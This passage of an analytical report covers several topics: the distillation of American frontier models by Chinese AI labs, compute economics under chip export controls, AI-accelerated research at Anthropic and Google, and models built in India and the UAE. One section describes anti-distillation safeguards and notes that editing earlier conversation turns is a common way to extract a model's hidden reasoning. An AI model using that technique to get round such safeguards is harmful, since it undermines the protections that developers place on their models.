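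Z.ai's experience fits this explanation. Anthropic says Z.ai tried to extract Fable's hacking skills before releasing GLM-5.3, gave up because of the safeguards, and turned to another American company's top model. According to the agencies' advisory, Z.ai had distilled billions of tokens from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by mid-2026. GLM-5.3 then scored just below GPT-5.5 on Epoch AI's hacking index. That is about what one would expect if Z.ai had distilled it mainly from GPT-5.5, though Z.ai could also have improved the model by training it on hacking problems whose answers a program can check.

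However, Anthropic says its own research shows that distilling a frontier model's general reasoning can improve a student model's hacking ability even when the examples contain little about hacking. If so, filters alone would not have kept Kimi K3 so far behind. Moonshot may have put less effort into hacking ability, as it later did on purpose with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The test results therefore do not show that Moonshot distilled Claude.

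### Main reason or one factor

An American official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. The agencies call it the core of the Chinese companies' strategy. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

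The published evidence favours the second view. DeepSeek greatly improved R1-Zero's reasoning through reinforcement learning, without example solutions from a teacher model, though V3, the model it started from, may already have learned from American outputs. Lambert writes that distillation mostly gives a model its first reasoning habits, and that it matters less as developers put more effort into reinforcement learning. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, likewise calls it a useful start but far from the main driver of Chinese progress.

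Distillation probably matters, since companies would be unlikely to risk their reputations and maintain thousands of false accounts for data of little value. Distilled data may help most in fields where a developer has no good examples of its own. Lambert mentions advanced physics, where American models are far ahead.

A developer could settle the dispute by training two copies of a large model, one with the distilled data and one without. No Chinese developer has published such a comparison, and neither Anthropic nor the American agencies have published an estimate of how many months distillation saves.

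American developers also train their models on answers from Chinese ones. Thinking Machines used answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning its Inkling model, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. This was legal because Moonshot publishes its models openly, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to train competitors.

### Safeguards against distillation

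Anthropic looks for accounts that behave alike, tries to trace them to a single company, and bans them together. It blocks requests that its filters identify as distillation and can require users it suspects to prove their identity. Claude shows a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text. Editing the earlier parts of a conversation is a common way to extract the hidden reasoning, and since Fable 5.1 Anthropic has limited how new accounts can do this.

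Summaries of a model's reasoning offer only partial protection against distillation. In *The Distillation Game*, student models learned less from summaries than from full reasoning, but usually more than from final answers alone. The agencies also recommend subtly changing the answers given to suspected distillers to make them less useful for training. That could harm ordinary customers wrongly flagged as distillers, and they might never find out.

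Progress has not visibly slowed since Anthropic strengthened its safeguards in the summer. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot published in November, was closer to the frontier by Raschka's measure than Kimi K3 had been. But Moonshot could have trained it partly on answers it had collected before the stronger safeguards. *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, a piece by an investor in Interconnected, predicts that a complete cut-off would be only a temporary setback, and that it would hurt independent developers most because the large technology companies have more data of their own.

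### Staying close without overtaking

A developer that relied on distillation alone would always be behind, because it could not start until the leader had released a model and would then need time to collect answers, train and test. Collection can start quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to it within 24 hours. But if training and testing took three months, the lag would be at least three months, however many chips the follower had.

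The leader can lengthen this lag by keeping its best models private. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which are not open to the general public. If keeping models private fixed the order of leader and followers, that order would depend on access to models, and lifting the chip controls would not end it.

Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls, because extracting capabilities at scale takes advanced chips. Training on the answers takes very little compute, however. If Alibaba had turned its exchanges into 1.5 million examples of 5,000 tokens each, training a model with V4 Pro's 49 billion active parameters on them once would take:

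6 × 49 billion × 7.5 billion = 2.2 × 10²¹ operations

V4 Pro's main training run took about 4,400 times as many. Chip controls can limit the size of the student model and the reinforcement learning that follows, but they can hardly prevent this step.

Chinese developers do not rely on distillation alone, so they could still take the lead, but only by finding improvements that they cannot distill from another model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that many of the most important advances, including reasoning models, came from companies with plenty of compute, and says there is no reason to expect developers with less to innovate faster. Reinforcement learning can make a distilled model better than its teacher model on tasks with checkable answers, but it requires enough chips to generate millions of long attempts.

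## What a shortage of chips limits besides training

A developer that has trained a model as good as the leaders' still needs chips to serve it to customers, to test ideas for the next model and to run the AI agents that now help with research. The lag in capability doesn't directly measure whether the developer has enough chips for these uses. A developer could be four months behind on the ECI and still have to turn away most of the people who want to use its model.

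### How developers divide their compute

Serving a popular model can soon take more compute than training it did. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, and running the finished model takes about two. DeepSeek trained V4 Pro on 33 trillion tokens, so its main run took as much calculation as serving:

33 trillion × 6 ÷ 2 = 99 trillion tokens

The hosting company Fireworks was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day in August 2026. A host running only V4 Pro at that rate would use as much compute in about two and a half days as it took to train the model. In practice it would take longer, because hosts store and reuse much of the computation for text the model has already read.

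Epoch AI concludes that most compute spending at AI companies goes to experiments rather than final training runs, partly because developers need large tests to find out whether a new method still works in a large model. MiniMax and Z.ai still bear this cost, even though they can copy some of what the leaders discover.

A precise breakdown of how chips are used would soon be out of date. According to Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, Anthropic has built software that lets it switch the same chips between developing models, speeding up its own work, and serving customers.

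A formula by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gives a rough idea of what a shortage of chips costs in research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses it to combine the two things that research needs, labour and compute for experiments:

speed of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

A developer with the same staff as the leader and a tenth of the compute would progress at 35 percent of the leader's speed (0.1^0.45). It would need almost seven times the staff to match the leader's speed. A tenfold disadvantage is realistic, since Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

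Chinese models have kept up much better than that, most likely because their developers got many improvements from published research and other companies' models. The formula covers only the improvements a developer finds for itself.

### Serving customers in China

Alibaba, which runs a large cloud business, has estimated how much the chip shortage could slow its growth. Its AI and cloud revenue grew by 53 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026. In November, days after BIS announced the remote-access rule, its chief executive, Eddie Wu, told analysts that growth could slow to between 30 and 45 percent (Ganglani, 2026, *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips*). *阿里巴巴：国产算力进度超预期* (Chen, 2026) reports that this range applies to the next fiscal year, which starts in April 2027. Wu expects growth to return to 50 percent or more in 2028, when Alibaba's own chip unit, T-Head,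 should be producing in volume.

After one year of slower growth, Alibaba's cloud revenue would be 5 to 15 percent lower than if it had kept growing at 53 percent, though it would still be growing fast. Caixin's *阿里受芯片管制下调短期云业务增速预期 即时零售明显减亏* (2026) attributes the lower growth forecast to the chip controls and adds that Alibaba may cut its target of more than 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2032. Alibaba's CEO, Wu Yongming, also cited a worldwide shortage of AI compute, which he said was especially severe in China, according to iFeng's *阿里CEO吴泳铭：AI算力仍供不应求* (2026).

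There were signs of strain before the new rule. After Z.ai released GLM-4.7 in December 2025, demand overwhelmed its servers, and it capped new sign-ups for its coding service at 20 percent of their earlier daily level. This account comes from an Asia Society opinion piece in favor of tighter controls, which also cites DeepSeek's frequent service problems.

Limits like these are weak evidence about the controls, because Anthropic also ran short of chips, and no export rule stops it from buying them. The article *Anthropic CEO* reports that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, said it had planned for tenfold growth in early 2026 but grew 80-fold on an annualised basis. The length of a shortage is better evidence when a company has the money to end it. Alibaba raised its capital spending by 60 percent in a year, to $7.5 billion in the third quarter, yet it expects to wait until 2028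 for enough chips. Prices of controlled chips inside China have also risen, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026).

Tencent expects the opposite problem. Its executives told analysts that the new rule would slow the training of its next model but would not affect its cloud business, because inference now runs on a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips. Tencent probably needs fewer additional chips than Alibaba, since it relies partly on smaller, more efficient models and the division that includes its cloud grew by only 9.4 percent. Both companies were talking to investors, and Alibaba has a particular reason to praise T-Head's chips because it plans to list the unit on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

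### Chinese models on foreign hardware

China has few AI chips to sell abroad. Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei could supply less than 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, even if it exported every chip. Its actual exports must be far smaller, because Chinese companies are short of chips themselves. The Asia Society piece warns that selling H200s to China would free some of Huawei's chips for export.

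Chinese models have spread much further than Chinese hardware. According to the Asia Society, they accounted for nearly 30 percent of the world's use of open-source AI in early 2026. Wei Sun, a Counterpoint Research analyst cited by EconoTimes, says Z.ai and Moonshot have supplied open models to American clients. An Indian or Brazilian company can run Kimi K3 on Nvidia chips that the model's developer could not legally have bought, without using any of China's own chip supply. A shortage of chips in China therefore does little to keep people elsewhere from using Chinese models.

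A shortage of chips also affects who gets paid. When another company hosts an open model, the host collects the customers' payments, and the developer may receive little of the money. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes a cycle in which revenue pays for compute, which brings in more revenue. He found that the frontier companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. China's leading AI firms earn far less from AI than OpenAI and Anthropic, so they have much less to reinvest even when they are allowed to buy chips.

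Epoch AI points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have been able to expand their compute faster than the world total because most AI compute still goes to other users. Once the leading companies use a much larger share, their compute can grow only about as fast as total production.

### How AI research could compound a lead

A lead in chips is more likely to become a lasting lead in models if AI starts doing AI research. Epoch AI warns that companies with more chips can run more copies of the best models to speed up their work. The gap in capability could then widen even if the ratio of the leaders' compute to the followers' stayed the same.

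Greenblatt's formula can illustrate why. Suppose AI agents did all the research, and the number of agents a developer could run depended only on its chips. A developer with a tenth of the leader's chips would then have a tenth of the labour as well as a tenth of the compute for experiments:

0.1^0.55 × 0.1^0.45 = 0.1

If AI agents did the research, the side with fewer chips would progress at 10 percent of the leader's speed, compared with 35 percent when people do the research. The leader would also get better agents sooner, which would speed it up further.

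No developer has automated research to that extent. Each new improvement also takes more work to find than the last, as Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. This works against the leader, who faces the harder problems first, while followers can learn from the solutions to easier ones.

#### Anthropic's faster progress

The best evidence that AI is speeding up research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

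METR measured this mainly with Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which includes unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main results:

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95 percent interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1–2.9 times |
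| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the full case.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. Tadepalli objects that Anthropic would also have had good reason to expand its compute for experiments as its researchers became more productive. Allowing for that, he puts AI's share below half. The disagreement matters less for a follower short of chips, because AI agents and experiments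 both need chips.

Cotra calculates how much AI would have to help researchers to double the overall pace of progress. Part of that progress comes from larger training runs, so software would have to improve two to three times as fast. If labour and compute for experiments matter about equally, labour would have to rise by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. She raises this to about ten because ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times, which is consistent with this, although people are poor judges of their own productivity.

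#### Google's slower result

Google reached a different conclusion about its own work a month earlier. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", though AI was automating some parts of that work. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google has one of the largest supplies of chips of any company, so if its report is right, a large supply had not been enough to start a compounding lead.

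In late November, however, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a significant factor in the laboratory's recent gains. Faridi (2026), in *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement For Latest AI Capability*, reports that he also credited it with faster releases. The effect may have grown since the October report, or he may have meant that AI helps with parts of the work, even though this help does not speed up the whole. The October finding deserves more weight because it is based on a measured index.

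### Whether followers can copy faster research

Followers do not have to repeat all the leader's research. Epoch AI notes that several developers produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, some with a fraction of the training compute. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. Anthropic evidently takes copying seriously, since it told METR that it made its redactions to protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

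If copying always took five months, faster progress at the frontier would widen the score gap without lengthening the lag. A five-month delay leaves a follower about 6 points behind when the frontier advances 14 ECI points a year, and about 12 points behind when it advances 28, a difference customers would notice.

But copying also takes chips, because the follower has to test the leader's discoveries. If the leader makes discoveries twice as fast, the follower has twice as many to test each month. The follower can also use AI agents, and Alibaba has already used Claude to help build its training systems. But the follower cannot run as many agents as a competitor with more chips.

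### How a growing lag would appear in the data

Suppose a follower is five months behind when the leader doubles its pace, and the follower keeps improving at the old pace. The lag stays at five months for the first five months, because the follower is still reaching levels that the leader reached before speeding up. The lag then grows by half a month every month, reaching eight and a half months after a year. The score gap starts to widen immediately, so it would give an earlier warning.

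In METR's comparison, the faster pace began in October 2025. Kimi K3 reached a level in July 2026 that American models had first reached in March, so Chinese developers have already matched some of the progress the leaders made after October. Their lag has not clearly increased, either with Kimi K3 or with later models. On Raschka's measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind in November.

Public models alone may be misleading, though. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that they could be read as showing steady progress with one jump, at Anthropic's Mythos, and that the acceleration becomes clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. A proper test would therefore need to include when American and Chinese developers finished their internal models, as well as the release dates.

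Even a clear increase in the lag could have other causes, such as the remote-access rule or stronger safeguards against distillation. AI-assisted research would be a more likely cause if the ratio of Chinese to American compute had held steady and an assessment like METR's found a much smaller speed-up at a Chinese developer. If it is the cause, American developers with few chips should fall behind too, and the lag should grow most on tasks with checkable answers, where METR found the acceleration. So far the opposite has happened in coding, where Dborin found that open models had nearly caught up by June 2026.

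## Models built in India

India is a useful test of whether chip controls have frozen the frontier, because American rules never stopped Indian companies from buying advanced chips in large numbers. The largest model trained in India was still more than a year behind the frontier when it came out in February 2026. Indian companies can already run foreign open-weight models that are much closer to the frontier.

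### Adapted and home-trained models

Sarvam AI, a start-up in Bengaluru, built its 2025 model, Sarvam-M, by further training Mistral Small, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. In February 2026 it announced two larger models. Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* says the company trained both from scratch in India, on chips provided through the IndiaAI Mission, the government's AI programme. The training text included code, mathematics and general web pages, and a large share of it was in the ten most widely spoken Indian languages.

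| Model | Developer | Parameters (active per token) | Training tokens | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam-1 | Sarvam | 2 billion | 4 trillion | From scratch |
| Sarvam-M | Sarvam | 24 billion | — | Mistral Small |
| Sarvam 30B | Sarvam | 32 billion (2.4 billion) | 16 trillion | From scratch |
| Sarvam 105B | Sarvam | 106 billion (10.3 billion) | 12 trillion | From scratch |
| PARAM-1 | BharatGen | 2.9 billion | — | From scratch |
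| Param2 | BharatGen | 17 billion (2.4 billion) | — | — |

Sarvam trained both models' parameters from scratch but used some of DeepSeek's methods. Sarvam 105B uses the compressed attention memory that DeepSeek developed for V2, and Sarvam trained both models with a version of GRPO, DeepSeek's reinforcement learning method.

Distillation is harder to trace. Sarvam says it produced all the example answers for fine-tuning internally, which suggests it did not collect them from a closed model. But it could have generated them by running an open-weight model on its own chips.

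BharatGen, a group led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, trained PARAM-1 on Hindi and English, and its Param2 covers English and India's 22 officially recognised languages, according to *Agaram 2.5B* (2026). That paper introduces a 2.5-billion-parameter Tamil model, also trained from scratch, and notes that most open Tamil models adapt a foreign one. In 2025 Krutrim, founded by Bhavish Aggarwal of the ride-hailing company Ola, used the design of Mistral's NeMo model for its 12-billion-parameter Krutrim-2.

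Sarvam released its newest model, an update called Sarvam-105B-1711, on 22 November 2026. Kanchwala reports in *India's Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model* that it averaged 73.9 on eight tests of conversational agents, almost level with Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (74.0) and well above OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna (66.3). The Google and OpenAI models are small and cheap, so these scores show little about how far Sarvam is from the frontier. In July, Sarvam had also announced plans to train a model with more than a trillion parameters from scratch in India, according to Kanchwala's *Sarvam Bets Big On India's AI Future With Trillion-Parameter Model*.

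### General capability

By Sarvam's own results, its 105B model was about as good as foreign open-weight models of its size, but Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026) ranked it well below them.

| Test | Tested by | Sarvam 105B | GLM-4.5-Air (Z.ai) | gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | Sarvam | 81.7 | 81.4 | 80.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | Sarvam | 78.7 | 75.0 | 80.1 |
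| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | Sarvam | 71.7 | 59.5 | 72.3 |
| Tau2 (long tasks with tools) | Sarvam | 68.3 | 53.2 | 65.8 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | Sarvam | 45.0 | 57.6 | 50.6 |
| TerminalBench Hard (computer tasks) | Artificial Analysis | 1.5 | 20.5 | — |
| Intelligence Index | Artificial Analysis | 18 | 23 | 33 |

CAISI found a similar pattern with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which looked weaker on tests its developer had not reported. Sarvam 105B failed almost all difficult tasks in a computer terminal and tended to make up answers when it should have given none. It did better on some other agent tasks, where Artificial Analysis placed it ahead of GLM-4.5-Air.

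On the same index, Sarvam 30B scored 12 and the older Sarvam-M scored 8, so Sarvam has kept improving. But Mistral Small 4, a newer model from the family Sarvam built Sarvam-M on, scored 27. Sarvam could probably have reached a higher general score by adapting that model than by training its own.

The index scores give a minimum for the lag. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b beat Sarvam 105B by 15 points but is slightly weaker on the ECI than o1, which OpenAI released in December 2024. If the two indexes rank these models in the same order, the frontier had passed Sarvam 105B's level at least 14 months before February 2026. The lag could be much longer, since this method doesn't show when the frontier first reached that level.

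Sarvam's own figures also imply a long lag, at least ten months on GPQA Diamond. Sarvam reports that OpenAI's small o4-mini, released in April 2025, scored 81.4 percent on that benchmark, nearly 3 points above Sarvam 105B.

BharatGen's Param2 appears to have no comparable score. It uses as many active parameters as Sarvam 30B, so it is unlikely to be closer to the frontier than Sarvam 105B.

### Indian languages

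Sarvam AI designed its models partly to handle Indian languages with less computation. A model splits text into tokens before processing it, and a tokenizer built mainly for English breaks a Tamil or Odia word into many small pieces. If a word takes six tokens instead of two, the model needs about three times as much computation to write it. Sarvam AI reports that its tokenizer uses fewer tokens per word than those of other open models, with the largest savings in less common languages such as Santali and Manipuri.

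To test quality, Sarvam wrote 110 questions in English and translated them into 22 languages, using both each language's own script and the Latin letters that many Indians use in messages. Google's Gemini 3 compared answers from two models at a time, judging fluency, correct use of the language and script, usefulness and length. Sarvam 105B won 90 percent of its comparisons on average, and 84 percent in science, mathematics and coding.

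These results are good evidence that Sarvam has an advantage in the languages it trained for, though a company that designs its own test can favour its own strengths. They cannot be used to calculate how long Sarvam lags behind leading American models, because they do not show when one of those models first reached the same quality.

Many Indian languages have little natural text for training models, according to NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026). NVIDIA used Google's open-weight Gemma model to translate English documents, producing about 2.5 trillion tokens in 12 Indian languages and 327 billion in ten others. Developers can use this text, but translated English documents may contain little about Indian life and institutions.

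### The IndiaAI Mission's chips

In March 2024 the Indian cabinet approved ₹103.7 billion (about $1.2 billion at 85 rupees to the dollar) over five years for the IndiaAI Mission. The mission approves private cloud companies to supply most of its chips, rather than buying them itself, and pays part of the bill for eligible users.

The number of chips on offer rose quickly. *India's Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025), a release from PIB, the government's press office, put the total at 34,333 in May 2025. *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,231 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026) put it at 38,231 in March 2026. A later report, *MeitY adds 24,000 GPUs to strengthen AI innovation*, gives a total of 62,000 and a target of 200,000.

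These totals include chips much weaker than an H100, and so does the average price of ₹65 per hour that the government usually advertises. Lokmat Times' *IndiaAI Mission* (2025) gives ₹92 (about $1.08) an hour for an H100. That is 60 percent of ₹153, the lowest on-demand bid in the government's tender, and roughly half the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed for its H800s.

Of the 190 projects approved by March 2026, 78 belonged to government bodies and 46 to start-ups and small businesses. The IndiaAI Mission had also chosen 12 organisations to build Indian models, including Sarvam, BharatGen and Tech Mahindra but not Krutrim, according to a PIB list. ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026) counted 20 model proposals by July.

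Sarvam received the best-documented award. veda.ng, a personal site that compiles official and press figures, cites reports that Sarvam was allotted 4,096 H100s for six months at a cost of ₹2.47 billion, about $29 million. That would be 17.9 million chip-hours at about ₹138 each. The price is close to the tender bids, which makes the reported allocation more credible.

Sources disagree on how much of the ₹2.47 billion the government paid. PIB's *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution* (2026) describes the full amount as government support. Pratyush Kumar, Sarvam's co-founder, said the government gave about 20 start-ups a 40 percent discount, which it paid to the cloud companies. The press reports also put the subsidy at 40 percent. However, Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* quotes an unnamed person familiar with the scheme as saying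 that the government covers the whole compute bill for foundation models. In return for its support, the government may take a 1 to 2 percent stake in Sarvam, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*.

#### Idle chips

Much of this capacity has gone unused. According to figures that veda.ng takes from *The Economic Times*, providers had committed 33,099 chips, the mission had assigned 12,638 of them, and users were running only 7,418. Telecom Live's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (2026) blamed slow allocation and deployment, and users' lack of money.

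The official count of hours also suggests low use. By July 2026 the mission had approved 9.3 million chip-hours for 237 projects, enough to keep 38,231 chips busy for about ten days. Sarvam's reported allocation alone is larger than this, so the count probably excludes the model developers, or Sarvam received fewer hours than reported. Adding all of Sarvam's reported hours would still bring the total to only a month of full use.

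In October a senior official told Business Standard that "there is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now" (*Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms*, 2026). The government planned to let providers sell spare capacity to customers anywhere in the world. It also promised to buy five years of computing time from the winners of the next tender, which was for 10,000 more chips.

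### American rules in practice

The mission's tenders show no sign that American rules kept advanced chips out of India. The first round secured 12,896 H100s and 1,480 H200s. In May 2025 the Indian company Yotta was offering Nvidia's B200, which China could not legally buy. Sarvam later obtained more chips privately for its hosting business, according to Rediff's *Sarvam AI Co-Founder Counters Social Media Scrutiny On Token Factory* (2026).

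The diffusion rule's basic cap of roughly 50,000 H100-class chips for 2025 to 2027 could have constrained India. The mission's 38,231 chips would have fitted under the cap, but purchases by other Indian companies would also have counted towards it. A programme of 200,000 H100-class chips would have exceeded even the doubled cap. The rule may have made some investors hesitate between January and May 2025, but the administration withdrew it before it could block an order.

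The cap would not have prevented India from training a model much larger than Sarvam 105B. At the speed DeepSeek achieved with V3, 50,000 H100s in one cluster could have matched Epoch AI's speculative estimate of GPT-5's training compute in about 45 days:

6.6 × 10²⁵ ÷ (50,000 × 340 trillion) = 3.9 million seconds

India is also not one of the five countries for which the November 2026 rule added licence requirements. But the rule affects India's plan to sell spare computing power worldwide, because an Indian data centre may now need an American licence to serve large Chinese customers.

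### Money, data and skilled staff

Indian critics of American policy mostly object to India's dependence on others and to the diffusion rule's tiers. The government's Digital India site notes that GPUs are "primarily manufactured in one country", a complaint more about concentrated supply than about export rules. Indian practitioners interviewed for *India's AI compute race* (Singh, 2026) mostly named other obstacles.

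Omprakash Subbarao, who runs a research and development company at the Indian Institute of Science, said that "50,000 H100s will not save you" if there is too little text in Indian languages to train on. He also said India lacked researchers who could work on new model designs and prepare training data. Kanishk Agrawal of the IT company Judge Group India also thought that getting good data and experienced staff was the larger long-term problem. Hari Balaji of the consultancy EY India wanted the mission to concentrate its chips on a few strong developers, because size matters so much at the frontier.

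Their complaints about chips concerned how India allocates them. Abhijeet Kate, a cloud consultant, said a seven-day limit on leases made it risky to fine-tune models. Subbarao wanted multi-year commitments for developers of large models, and said many of the available chips were better suited to inference than to training.

Sarvam's record supports the view that chips were not its main constraint. Its reported cluster was twice the size of the one DeepSeek used for V3, and its allocation of 17.9 million chip-hours was more than six times what V3 took. Sarvam's main training runs were much smaller:

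- Sarvam 105B: 6 × 10.3 billion × 12 trillion = 7.4 × 10²³ operations
- Sarvam 30B: 6 × 2.4 billion × 16 trillion = 2.3 × 10²³ operations

At V3's speed, both runs together would have taken about 800,000 chip-hours, or 4 percent of the allocation. Sarvam also needed chips for experiments, reinforcement learning and generating training data, and it may have used its chips less efficiently than DeepSeek or received them late. Even so, an experienced team could probably have trained a stronger model with the same allocation. Sarvam had no earlier model of this size to learn from, and government support began only ten months before it announced the 105B.

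A shortage of data explains less about the general scores. Sarvam trained the 105B on 12 trillion tokens, not far short of V3's 14.8 trillion, though the quality may have differed. Data is a more serious limit for Indian-language models. India's AI mission spends more than 40 percent of its budget on compute. In *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* (2026), Sahdev argues that it should spend more on data, because compute gets cheaper without government help and Indian-language data does not.

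Money becomes the larger obstacle for a developer trying to reach the frontier. At the price reported for Sarvam's chips, a training run with GPT-5's estimated compute would cost about ₹7.4 billion, or $87 million, excluding research and staff. That is 7 percent of the mission's five-year budget, but by February 2026 the agency running the mission had received just ₹4 billion. Alibaba's capital spending in a single quarter was about six times the mission's budget. Sarvam raised $234 million from private investors in June 2026, too late to fund the 105B (CNA, *Indian AI model developer Sarvam raises US$234 million*, 2026).

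Sarvam has also begun to host stronger foreign models. Its Token Factory service runs DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro on chips in India, according to Business Standard's *Explained* (2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro was only about two months behind the frontier when it was released. Critics said that hosting Chinese models strayed from Sarvam's aim of building Indian ones. Kumar replied that many Indian companies need fast service and want their data to stay in the country.

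## Models built in the Gulf and other countries

Indian companies could buy advanced chips but had little money for training large models. The Gulf states have the money, but since October 2023 exporters have needed American licences to send them advanced chips. French and South Korean developers have been able to buy chips without such licences throughout. If they trail the frontier at least as far as Chinese developers do, something other than chip rules must be holding them back.

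### The UAE's Falcon models

The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a state research centre in Abu Dhabi, released Falcon-180B in September 2023. Epoch AI scores it at 111.7 on the ECI, 9 points above the best earlier Chinese model in its table. Alibaba's Qwen-14B passed it 18 days later. The margins of error are also wide, and the table leaves out some Chinese companies, such as Baidu. Still, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) was at least level with China at that point.

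Both models were far behind the frontier. GPT-4 scored 14.5 points more than Falcon-180B, a gap equal to over two years of progress at the pace of that period, and had come out almost six months earlier. The lag was therefore at least that long, but Epoch AI's scores start in 2023, so they can't show when an American model first reached Falcon's level.

TII did not lack computing power. It trained the model on 3.5 trillion tokens, using chips rented from Amazon:

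6 × 180 billion × 3.5 trillion = 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations

Falcon-180B was trained with slightly more compute than DeepSeek used for V3, which came out 15 months later and scored 21 points higher. Meta's Llama 2-70B, released seven weeks before Falcon-180B, scored about the same as Falcon-180B with less than a quarter of the compute.

The next Falcon model in Epoch AI's table, from May 2024, has only 11 billion parameters and scored 109.1. TII turned to smaller models after the United States introduced the licence requirement. The requirement may have contributed to this change, though TII could still legally rent chips from American companies.

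### K2 Think

The UAE's best-known reasoning model is K2 Think, from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), also in Abu Dhabi. It is unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. *K2-Think* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes how MBZUAI built the first version by improving Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, in three stages.

First, they fine-tuned it on long worked solutions from a public dataset, which a Chinese team had collected from its own reasoning model. Most of the gain in mathematics came in the first third of this training. The model's score on the AIME 2024 competition levelled off at about 79 percent.

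Second, they used GRPO, DeepSeek's reinforcement learning method, on nearly 92,000 problems with checkable answers. This added only about 5 percentage points on AIME 2024. The same training applied directly to Alibaba's model added almost 40 points, but that model started much lower and still scored worse. Cheng and colleagues suspect that heavy fine-tuning had left their own model less able to explore other ways of reasoning.

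Third, they added steps that run when the model answers a question. A separate model writes a short plan for each question, K2 Think produces three answers, and another model compares them in pairs and picks the best. The public version ran on chips from the American company Cerebras at about 2,000 tokens per second, ten times the usual speed.

Cheng and colleagues claimed "frontier performance" in mathematics, based on 263 questions. The table splits these into 90 from three competitions and 173 from a harder set, Omni-MATH-HARD.

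| Model (percent correct) | Three competitions | Omni-MATH-HARD | All 263 questions | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2 Think, full system | 81.9 | 60.7 | 68.0 | 71.1 | 64.0 |
| K2 Think, without the added help | 76.8 | 56.7 | 63.6 | — | — |
| gpt-oss-120b | 85.4 | 57.8 | 67.2 | 77.0 | 74.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 86.0 | 53.2 | 64.4 | 79.5 | 66.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 (original) | 62.2 | 51.3 | 55.1 | 71.1 | 61.0 |
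| GPT-5 | 92.9 | 73.6 | 80.2 | 86.0 | 82.7 |

K2 Think narrowly outscored gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek V3.1, but it had help from a planner and a judge, while they answered each question alone. Without that help, it scores below both. Its lead also comes entirely from Omni-MATH-HARD. Soon after the release, researchers at ETH Zurich found that about half of that benchmark's questions were in K2 Think's training data. They also objected to comparing a system that picks from three answers with models that give one.

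The paper's text also mistakenly says that K2 Think beat OpenAI's small gpt-oss-20b in programming by 64 to 42 percent. The paper's table gives gpt-oss-20b 73 percent.

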